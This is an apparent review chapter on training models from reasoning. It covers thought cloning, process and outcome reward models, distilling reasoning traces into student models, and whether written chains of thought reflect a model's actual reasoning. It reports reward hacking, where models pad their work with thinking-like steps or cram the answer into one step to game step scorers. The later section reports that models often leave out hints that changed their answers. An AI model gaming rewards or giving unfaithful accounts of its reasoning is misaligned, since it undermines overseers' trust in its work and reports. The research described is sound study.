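Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, copied steps written in English. Their agent moves through nine simulated rooms to carry out instructions such as fetching a key or opening a door, and sees only a small area in front of it. At each moment one part of the agent generates a thought, and another part uses the thought to choose an action. For a thought *h* and action *a*, the training loss at each moment is

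−α log p(h | instruction, observations, earlier thoughts) − log p(a | instruction, observations, h),

where α, which they set to 2, determines how much the thoughts count.

The thoughts in the training data came from a hand-coded program that solves these tasks, not from people, although the paper's subtitle refers to "Imitating Human Thinking". Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the program's internal states into phrases such as "open red door to explore", and produced a million demonstrations this way. They added some random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real recordings.

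The agent learned faster than a behavior clone and finished training with a higher success rate. Its lead grew on tasks harder than those it had trained on. A version with nearly the same architecture but no training on thoughts did worse, so the larger network does not explain the improvement. When the researchers supplied the solver's own thoughts during testing, the agent succeeded almost every time. Most of its remaining failures therefore came from choosing the wrong thought rather than acting on it badly.

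These results show that an agent can benefit from a clean translation of a program's plan. Hu and Clune hope to use online videos of people talking while they play games. Such commentary would have the same gaps as think-aloud reports, and players entertaining an audience may say things that have little to do with their next move.

During training, an early version of the agent always acted on the solver's perfect thoughts. In testing, it had to rely on its own thoughts, and when one was wrong, it kept switching between bad plans because it had never practiced recovering from a mistake. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

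### Scoring the learner's own steps

Scoring addresses the same weakness by giving the learner feedback on its own steps. A *process reward model*, usually itself a language model, reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. An *outcome reward model* scores the solution as a whole. Researchers use either kind to pick the best of many attempted solutions or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

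*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task, using school mathematics problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. To train the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions from the model. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The paper also treats fine-tuning on human-written solutions as process supervision.

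The table's last column shows the share of solutions with a right answer that human raters judged to have at least one wrong step.

| What the model trained on | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
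| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on steps made little difference to the answers but a large difference to the reasoning behind them. But the figures for faulty steps are imprecise. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if a step counted as faulty only when both raters said so, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The gap between the last two rows is therefore too small to mean much. Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that the outcome reward model's scores agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with the right-or-wrong labels it had trained on. They say this may be specific to these problems.

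*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more data. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

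They ranked whole solutions by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. A solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.73, while one whose steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.34, so one doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. Choosing the highest-ranked of many attempts solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

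The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data. They attribute this to step labels showing where a solution went wrong, whereas an outcome label shows only that it did.

### Labels from how often continuations succeed

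Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, produced them automatically. They stop a solution after a given step and have a language model finish it several times. If N is the number of continuations, the step's "soft" label is

(continuations that reach the right answer) / N,

and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. They used eight continuations and trained on the hard labels.

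In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, from which 4 × (10 − 4) makes 24. If six of eight continuations reach 24, the step's soft label is 0.75. If a weaker model writes the continuations and only one of eight reaches 24, the same step's label is 0.125. The step 4 + 9 = 13 is also correct arithmetic, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, so its label is 0 with either model unless a continuation goes back and starts again.

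These labels therefore measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, which depends partly on the model that continues from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) criticizes this approach because a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while continuations estimate the chance of future success. A mistaken step can also receive credit when a continuation corrects the mistake.

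The labels were still useful for training. With rewards from Wang and colleagues' step scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. With rewards from an outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring the steps added about two points on each set.

Later work made the labeling more efficient. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a search for the first mistake in a wrong solution, starting from the middle. If no continuation from there reaches the correct answer, the first mistake is probably in the first half, and the search repeats on that half.

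The quality of such labels varies. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. *SCOPE* (2025) reports 31.5 out of 100 for a Math-Shepherd scorer and 56.5 for one trained on OpenAI's human labels, though the two also used different underlying language models. The paper's own automatic method reached 54.4.

### Why reasoning models trained mainly on outcomes

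Despite the early success of process reward models, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, without one. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's score on a competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from its successor, R1, solved 92.8% of Lightman and colleagues' 500 problems in a single attempt.

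DeepSeek tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them. Single steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And training with a learned scorer encourages *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek still found process reward models good for ranking finished solutions and guiding searches, but thought the benefit too small for the computation they needed in large-scale training.

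*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of reward hacking. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to write more steps that sounded like thinking and fewer that attempted the solution, where it could make a mistake. Under another reward scheme, it learned to put its entire answer into one very long step, so there were no separate steps to score.

DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on written reasoning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training by fine-tuning on thousands of examples written in a more human, conversational style.

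OpenAI has not published the training recipe for its o1 and o3 models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says they are believed to have been trained with process rewards as well as outcome rewards, but this is an inference from OpenAI's earlier research.

Other groups have had mixed results. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate process reward models were little or no help in choosing among solutions from R1 and a similar model, QwQ-32B, and were sometimes worse than taking the most common answer. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scoring them, and none worked.

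Later research on step scorers relies less on human labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge each step of a solution and then the final answer, but rewards it only for judging the answer correctly. With 3,200 example solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, far above the 2025 figures. It also outscored much larger general models prompted to do the same job, such as GPT-5.4-Instruct, but scored below o1-mini. Rewarding outcomes can evidently teach a model to check steps, at least where checking them helps it judge the answer.

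### A grader and an expert's untidy route

None of these scorers asks how a demonstrator would have solved the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as

R = Σ r_t(x, z₁, …, z_t),

where x is the problem and the z's are the steps so far. The demonstrator does not appear in this formula. A Game of 24 player who tries differences and one who works back from 4 × 6 can both write steps that earn full marks, so a learner rewarded in this way has no reason to adopt one player's method over the other's.

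A scorer can even penalize the demonstrator's own route. Suppose an expert is working out how to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. She adds 4 and 9 to get 13, sees that 10, 13 and 13 lead nowhere, and goes back. Then she subtracts 9 from 13 to get 4, subtracts that 4 from 10 to get 6, and multiplies 6 by the original 4 to get 24. Her arithmetic and answer are correct. But Uesato and colleagues told their raters that a major mistake includes any step after which the solution can't be reached "without undoing that step". Her first addition is such a step, so by their rule it counts as incorrect. So does everything after it, including the three steps that solve the problem, even though a student who wrote only those steps would get full marks.

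Lightman and colleagues' instructions are more lenient. A step that is correct, reasonable and easy to check can be neutral even if it makes no progress, so her addition might be labeled neutral. An expert who guesses that a pattern always holds, and refutes the guess two lines later, would probably do worse, because the false guess would be labeled negative and labelers stopped at the first negative step.

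This kind of grading suits solutions without false starts. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) relies on the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is, and acknowledges that this fails when a later step repairs an earlier mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) makes automatic labels stricter by counting a continuation as a failure for a step if it succeeds only by correcting that step. This is sensible for judging correctness, but it removes credit that an expert's false start might otherwise have received.

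*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) offers a way to represent recovery. The model estimates a probability b that a step breaks a valid solution and a probability r that it repairs an invalid one. If v is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterward is

v(1 − b) + (1 − v)r.

Suppose the expert's false start has a break probability of 0.8, so v falls from 1 to 0.2. If going back has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, v rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. Under Lightman and colleagues' multiplication, a step that scored 0.2 would keep the whole solution's score at 0.2 or below. The new method also outperformed an established process reward model by an average of 5.6% in guided search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

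A scorer that doesn't penalize detours is fairer to the expert, but it treats all detours the same. It would reward a student who first tried 9 + 10 as much as one who made the expert's false start.

### Inferring a reward from expert reasoning

The scoring rule can instead be learned from the demonstrator's own reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a method for this called Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL). Like other inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes that the expert's behavior, here a written chain of thought, is close to optimal under some unknown reward.

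The method trains a *critic* to tell good reasoning from bad, and alternates this with training the student to please the critic. The obvious approach would be to label all of the expert's texts as good and all of the student's as bad, but the critic might then learn only to recognize the expert's writing style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore label the data differently:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
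| The expert's reasoning | Good |
| The student's reasoning, if it reaches the expert's answer | Good |
| The student's reasoning, if it reaches another answer | Bad |
| The expert's reasoning with errors deliberately inserted | Bad |

The reward for a token (a word or word fragment) is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the critic's estimated probability that the token belongs to good reasoning. The reward is 0 when D is 0.5, about 2.2 when D is 0.9, and about −2.2 when D is 0.1. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last.

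The researchers tested three small language models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad academic exam. With the best choice of scoring frequency, R-AIRL did better than fine-tuning on the expert's texts in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. On the mathematics problems, one model reached 85.8% accuracy with R-AIRL when only the last fragment was scored, compared with 70.1% with fine-tuning. Scoring every fragment lowered the same model's accuracy to 38.4%, because the critic's mistakes added noise to the reward. The sparsest scoring, which least resembles a process reward model, worked best in seven of the nine combinations.

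The critic was also useful after training, when using it to choose among 16 attempts beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the model that had fallen to 38.4%. The same model gained 3 points when it was at 85.8%.

The best evidence that the critic evaluates individual steps comes from a test in which the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution and checked whether the critic's reward dropped most sharply near the change. In the best case, the sharpest drop came within seven fragments of the change 86.1% of the time, but chance alone would give about 56%. A stricter version of the test gives stronger evidence, with one critic placing the error within a single fragment 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The critics had trained on deliberately corrupted solutions, however, so the test may overstate how well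 they find natural mistakes.

R-AIRL treats the expert's untidy route better than most graders do. It counts everything in the expert's text as good, including false starts, so a critic could learn to accept them. But it does not favor the expert's route over others. If the expert tries differences and the student works back from 4 × 6, it counts both texts as good because the answers agree. Fanconi and colleagues also found that critics trained on one subject helped choose among solutions in the others, in every combination they tried. That makes the critics more useful and suggests they had learned general signs of sound reasoning rather than the habits of a particular expert.

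The demonstrations limit what a critic could learn about anyone's thinking. People wrote the mathematics solutions, but language models wrote the reasoning for the other two subjects. A written solution may also omit the false starts that came before it.

A critic that rewarded fidelity to the expert's steps would need training data in which correct solutions by other routes were labeled as bad. Working back from 4 × 6, for example, would score lower whenever the expert had tried differences. The data would also need to record what the expert really did, including false starts. Anyone training a model to get answers right would have good reason not to use such labels, since they would penalize good solutions.

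## What a student model learns from copied reasoning traces

The standard way to pass a large language model's reasoning skills to a smaller one is to train the smaller model on the larger one's chains of thought. This form of distillation needs neither a grader nor a critic. The student sees every written step, so if a model can learn another model's procedure from text, it should do so here. Researchers have tested this by damaging or rewriting the traces before training and then checking what the student can still do.

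### How training on traces works

Distillation from traces usually goes as follows:

1. The teacher receives a set of problems and writes a trace and an answer for each.
2. The developers often discard the examples with wrong answers.
3. They show the student each problem followed by the teacher's text. At every point in that text, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token.
4. The training procedure adjusts the student to give a higher probability to the token the teacher actually wrote.
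5. After training, the student receives only a problem. It writes its own trace, one token at a time, and then an answer.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, write out the loss for this procedure. If x is the problem, r the trace, a the answer, and N the number of tokens in the trace and answer together, it amounts to

L = −(1/N) × [Σ log p(r_t | x, earlier r) + Σ log p(a_t | x, r, earlier a)].

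Suppose the teacher is working on 4, 9, 10 and 13 in the Game of 24, has written "I need a 4 and a", and continues with "6". A student that gives "6" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at this point, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. If the teacher had mistakenly written "7", the student would reduce its loss by predicting "7". The loss does not depend on whether a step is true or whether the student uses it. The answer also has little weight, since it accounts for only about 2% of the terms in the loss when there are 400 tokens of reasoning and 10 of answer.

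During training, the student always continues from the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The early version of Hu and Clune's agent had the same problem.

### The early dispute over imitation

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) reported that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses picked up its style but not its knowledge. Human raters found the fine-tuned models competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training data covered poorly, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT.

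Less than two weeks later, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft reported much better results in *Orca* (2023). They trained a 13-billion-parameter student on explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4, including step-by-step reasoning they had asked for. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Orca more than doubled the score of Vicuna-13B, a student of the same size trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The training data may explain much of the disagreement, since Orca was trained on far more of the steps behind the answers.

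DeepSeek's results in 2025 were stronger evidence for the value of traces. The company fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them with reasoning from R1, and used no reinforcement learning on these students. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 high-school competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning instead. The traces therefore gave the student an ability that its own trial and error had not produced, but we can't tell from these scores which features of the traces were responsible.

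### Wrong steps and irrelevant searches

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested the content of a trace's steps separately from their structure. Training on 17,000 long traces raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same competition by 40 points, to 56.7%. Training only on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points compared with training on correct ones, and removing words typical of reasoning also made little difference. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered accuracy much more. They concluded that the model learns mainly from the structure of a trace, and that the content of individual steps has little effect.

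This conclusion may not apply to every student model. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps, and this model had already learned a great deal of mathematics. The traces may have taught it only how to organize that knowledge.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided both difficulties by training students from scratch on traces that a program could check. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The demonstrator was A*, a search algorithm that gives each cell a score

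f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. A cell that is 3 moves from the start, and lies 2 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. No route through it can be shorter than 9 moves. A* always explores the cell with the lowest score next, and it logs a line whenever it adds a cell to its list of candidates or finishes with one.

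Students trained on these logs did much better than students trained on solutions alone. But when the researchers paired each maze with the log of a search through a different maze, the students did about as well as those trained on the correct logs, and better on kinds of maze missing from their training data.

The students with correct logs had not reliably learned A* either. They often wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths produced more correct paths but did not make the searches more valid, and in some cases the searches got worse. The length of a student's trace was also only weakly related to how much searching the maze required.

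The procedure cloning students described earlier did learn a maze search, but they had to choose each action from only the last snapshot of that search. A language model can attend to the maze itself while it writes the path, whatever its trace contains.

### Scrambled and swapped arithmetic

Irrelevant traces were much less useful in arithmetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. In one problem, the student has to find the number of organs in a salt marsh by working out how many manatees the marsh has and how many organs each manatee has, while ignoring a sentence about walruses. All the arithmetic wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12, so 21 + 18 makes 16.

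The researchers trained small language models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. They scrambled some of the training traces by shuffling all the tokens in their opening sentences together. Other students received traces from unrelated problems, or no traces. The table shows how often each student answered correctly. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

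| Training traces | 15 operations or fewer | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

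The student trained on traces from other problems correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, compared with 88% for the student trained without traces. Every trace the first student wrote belonged to some other problem. Both students succeeded mainly on short problems that a model can solve without writing anything down. The student with irrelevant traces was almost perfect on problems with up to four operations, but its accuracy fell to 30% at eleven. On problems longer than any in training, its score was close to that of always answering zero. Matching the irrelevant traces to each problem's number of operations made no difference.

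Scrambling the first 10% of sentences, which affected about 21% of the tokens, barely hurt the student's performance. The student learned to begin every trace with scrambled text, so none of its traces was valid, yet it did as well as the student trained on valid traces, even on the longest problems. One likely reason is that a trace has to begin with quantities stated in the problem, which the student can look up again, and the later sentences, where most of the calculation happens, were intact. Scrambling more of the trace hurt performance badly, though with 30% of sentences scrambled the student still did far better than without traces.

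The mazes and the word problems therefore give conflicting evidence about irrelevant traces. This might be because a maze answer consists of many moves, so the student can keep working on the problem while it writes them, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Right answers with the wrong working

Even the student that learned only from valid traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. On 15-operation problems, 0.5% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace, and on 23-operation problems this rose to 31.6%. Just over half of those invalid traces had no arithmetic or notation errors but used a quantity that the problem did not call for. In the manatee problem, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A student that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to another organ count gets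 the right total by luck.

Puduppully and colleagues also examined whether the student had learned to calculate only the quantities needed to answer the question. The student seldom wrote an unnecessary quantity, and its training traces never included one. But every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain, the one that nothing else depends on, so the student could have learned to calculate everything leading to it without considering the question.

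To separate these possibilities, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, the share of traces with unnecessary quantities rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. When the problems also contained more irrelevant statements, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unnecessary quantities were steps toward the end of the original chain. The student had partly learned a shortcut that fit its training data as well as the intended rule. Still, more than 90% of these traces contained no unnecessary quantities, so the student usually did respond to the question.

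### Missing and shortened reasoning

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter student model on 2,322 successful attempts by a teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, at tasks on websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The teacher wrote out its reasoning before each action. To test the effect of leaving this reasoning out, they repeated the training with it shortened or removed.

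| Reasoning in the training examples | Success on 381 new tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut off after 250 characters per block | 26.8% |
| No fine-tuning | 31.0% |

Without the reasoning, most of the benefit of training disappeared. Cutting the reasoning short was worse than removing it. The difference between 33.6% and 31.0% is only ten tasks and could be chance, but the shortest traces left the student less successful than before training. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. The loss rewards this, because the student has to predict an early stop if every training trace breaks off early.

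A student can also miss steps because the teacher never wrote them. When Lù and Reddy gave the teacher, Gemini, a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning did not get longer, and the student trained on it succeeded only 24.4% of the time. They suspect the teacher did more of its thinking out of view and wrote down something closer to a summary. This is only a hypothesis. The teacher also succeeded less often at its own tasks with the larger budget, so the demonstrations probably differed in other ways too.

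According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, first by fine-tuning and then with a little reinforcement learning. Students that learned from exact traces outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries, though O'Shei does not say by how much. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, stresses that protecting exact traces is important for cybersecurity.

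Singh and colleagues trained student models to rank passages by how well they answer a query. In standard distillation, the student learned to copy both the teacher's reasoning and its verdict. In EKLAV, the training examples still included the teacher's reasoning, but the researchers computed the loss only on the verdict. They moved part of the reasoning into the student's instructions and left the rest in place. At test time, the student received none of the teacher's reasoning and had to write its own.

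EKLAV raised the average ranking score of a student model with 8 billion parameters from 31.5 to 34.2 out of 100. The score was 30.3 when all the reasoning stayed in its usual place and was only excluded from the loss, so the improvement depended on moving some of the reasoning into the instructions. EKLAV also did better than standard distillation with three other student models.

In a related task, ranking tables, standard distillation beat training on answers alone when the test data resembled the training data. But on three of four less familiar test sets, the student trained only on answers did better than the one trained on the reasoning. The students could already reason before training, and copying the teacher may have replaced habits that worked better on unfamiliar data. However, the teacher's reasoning in EKLAV's training examples often contained the answer, so it is unclear how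 much the student learned from the reasoning itself.

### Habits that students inherit

Students also copy how often a teacher reconsiders. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to predict the product of a chemical reaction. After training on explanations of 40,000 reactions written by the teacher, Kimi K3, the student's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%.

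Before training, the student used phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" 11.9 times per thousand tokens, and they appeared in every trace. After training, it used them 0.27 times per thousand tokens, and they appeared in 13% of traces. The student had adopted the teacher's rate almost exactly, since the teacher's explanations used them 0.23 times per thousand tokens and in 11% of traces. Further training on the student's own correct answers raised accuracy to 42.8%, but the student still used these phrases only 0.33 times per thousand tokens.

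Such phrases are an imperfect sign that the student is reconsidering, and Aneesh and colleagues had not checked their count against human judgments. When they told the student to consider alternatives, the rate rose to 0.66 but accuracy did not improve. When they told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the student abandoned 31% of its correct answers and fixed only 6% of its incorrect ones. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the student never learned when to revise because the traces seldom showed revision. But Qwen3-8B had too few correct answers before training to show whether it already abandoned them so easily.

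Puduppully and colleagues deliberately taught a student model to do unnecessary work by training it on traces that correctly calculated every quantity in a problem, needed or not. On 15-operation problems, the share of the student's traces with no unnecessary calculations fell from 99.9% to 40%. Since 38% of the problems had nothing unnecessary to calculate, the student was adding extra steps to almost every problem that allowed them.

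### Rewriting traces in the student's style

If students absorb style so readily, a familiar style might be easier to learn from. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 5,000 coding examples from Claude Fable 5. One student, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, trained on the original traces. Another trained on the same questions and answers, but with new traces in the style of the Qwen family. The new traces raised the score from 64.6% to 68.3% on one coding test and from 52.4% to 59.5% on another.

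The gain on the first test is only six problems, and scores moved by much more than that during training. The student trained on the original traces scored 66.5% on this test partway through, dropped to 33.5%, and recovered to 64.6% by the end. The second test gives better evidence of a gain, because the student trained on rewritten traces led at every checkpoint. But Wang ran each version only once.

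Wang attributes the gains to familiarity. However, a third student trained on traces and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger member of its own family, and scored only 47.0% and 24.6%. Its answers also came from a different teacher, so this result does not refute the explanation, but it shows that a familiar style is not enough. The rewritten traces may also have helped because the model that wrote them could see the answer, which would have made it easier to write reasoning that led directly there. LeAct's explanations, which students learned from successfully, had the same advantage.

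Wang's results are compatible with OpenAI's because a summary leaves out steps, while a rewritten trace can be a full derivation in different words. Together, the results suggest that a student needs the intermediate steps more than the teacher's exact wording.

### A procedure or room to compute

One interpretation of these experiments is that the student learns rules for getting from each intermediate result in its trace to the next, and that these rules also work on new problems.

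The student may also learn a format that lets it do more computation before answering. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so one that writes 400 tokens before answering can do far more than one that answers immediately. At each new token, it can also use internal results from earlier tokens. In principle, it could solve a problem internally while writing about something else.

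The maze results are difficult to explain if students learn the procedure in their traces. When the traces come from other mazes, the best way to predict the next line is to ignore the current maze. A student that learns to do this writes a trace with no information about the maze, yet it still finds the path. Correct answers after invalid traces are weaker evidence against the idea that students learn the procedure, since a student might follow most of it and make a few mistakes that happen not to change the answer.

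The word-problem results are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that traces mainly provide room. A student trained on irrelevant traces wrote as much as one trained on valid traces, but did worse than one that wrote no trace. Learning to write irrelevant names and numbers may have used up capacity that the student needed for arithmetic. A fairer test would train the student to write a fixed string of filler, which provides room and is trivial to learn. Room also doesn't explain why cutting the web agent's reasoning to 250 characters was worse than removing it, since even a short trace provides more room than none.

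*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) reports another result that is hard to explain by room alone. The method changes how a teacher chooses its tokens so that its traces become much less useful for training students, without compromising the teacher's own performance. A student trained on either version could presumably have written traces of about the same length. OpenAI's comparison cannot separate the effect of the steps from the effect of room, because a summary reduces both.

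Some of the improvement may come simply from learning to reason more briefly. Aneesh and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter student on Kimi K3's explanations, which raised its accuracy from 26.3% to 79.0%. Before training, the student finished reasoning within the token limit in only 41% of its attempts, and it was right in 54% of those. If it had always finished and been right at the same rate, it would have scored about 54% without learning any chemistry, so learning to be brief could account for up to half of the gain.

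The procedure interpretation fits the word problems best, but only in a limited form. The student with valid traces scored 58% on 23-operation problems, far above the 18% for a student without traces, so it had learned steps that it could apply beyond its training. But it became much less reliable as problems grew longer. It scored 98.8% on 15-operation problems, and if it had applied the same rules equally reliably at every operation, it would have scored about 98% on the 23-operation problems.

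Even a student that perfectly learned the procedure in its traces might not have learned the procedure its teacher uses. Kimi K3 could see each reaction's product when it wrote its explanations. When it had to predict the products itself, it got 2.6% of reductions right. It usually failed because the problem did not name the reagent and it concluded that nothing would happen. After learning from Kimi K3's explanations, the smaller student got 31% of reductions right and the larger one 67%. The explanations that taught the students to predict products did not show how Kimi K3 itself predicts them.

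## Whether a written chain of thought reflects the thinking behind the answer

Developers who train a student model on a demonstrator's written reasoning might hope that the student will come to think as the demonstrator does. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The demonstrator's trace records its thinking.
2. Training makes the student's traces like the demonstrator's.
3. The student's answers depend on its traces in the way the text says.

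If all three are true, the argument goes, the student thinks as the demonstrator did.

A teacher divides 156 by 12 aloud. Twelve goes into 15 once and leaves 3. Bringing down the 6 makes 36, and 12 goes into 36 three times, so the answer is 13. A pupil who already remembers that 12 × 13 is 156 recites the same steps because the teacher likes to hear them, then says 13. The pupil's words match the teacher's exactly, but only the teacher's record the thinking behind the answer, because the pupil's answer doesn't depend on the steps.

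The teacher could check for this by interrupting after the first step and asking for the answer. The teacher could also plant a mistake, such as writing that 12 into 15 leaves 2, and have the pupil continue. A pupil who is really dividing would bring down the 6 to make 26 and end up with 12 remainder 2, while one who remembers the answer would still say 13. Neither check is conclusive, since a quick pupil could finish the division silently when interrupted, and a careful one could notice the mistake. Researchers use similar tests on language models, and they can also examine a model's internal activity.

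### Hints that the trace leaves out

In one common test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which people failed to mention influences that the experimenters had arranged.

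One way to test whether a chain of thought reflects the thinking behind an answer is to bias the question and check whether the model mentions the bias. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased questions by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority figure. This changed models' answers, but their chains of thought never mentioned it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that a chain of thought is complete.

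Young repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other open-weight models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Models differed in how often they acknowledged the hint when it changed their answer, from 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, some classifiers agreed with each other hardly more often than they would have by chance.

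Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

If a trace leaves out an influential hint, it is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still be accurate. Conversely, a trace that mentions the hint may misdescribe everything else. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore measures whether a model's explanation helps to predict its behavior. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question, and predicts how the first model will answer the altered one. The value of the explanation is

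(accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it).

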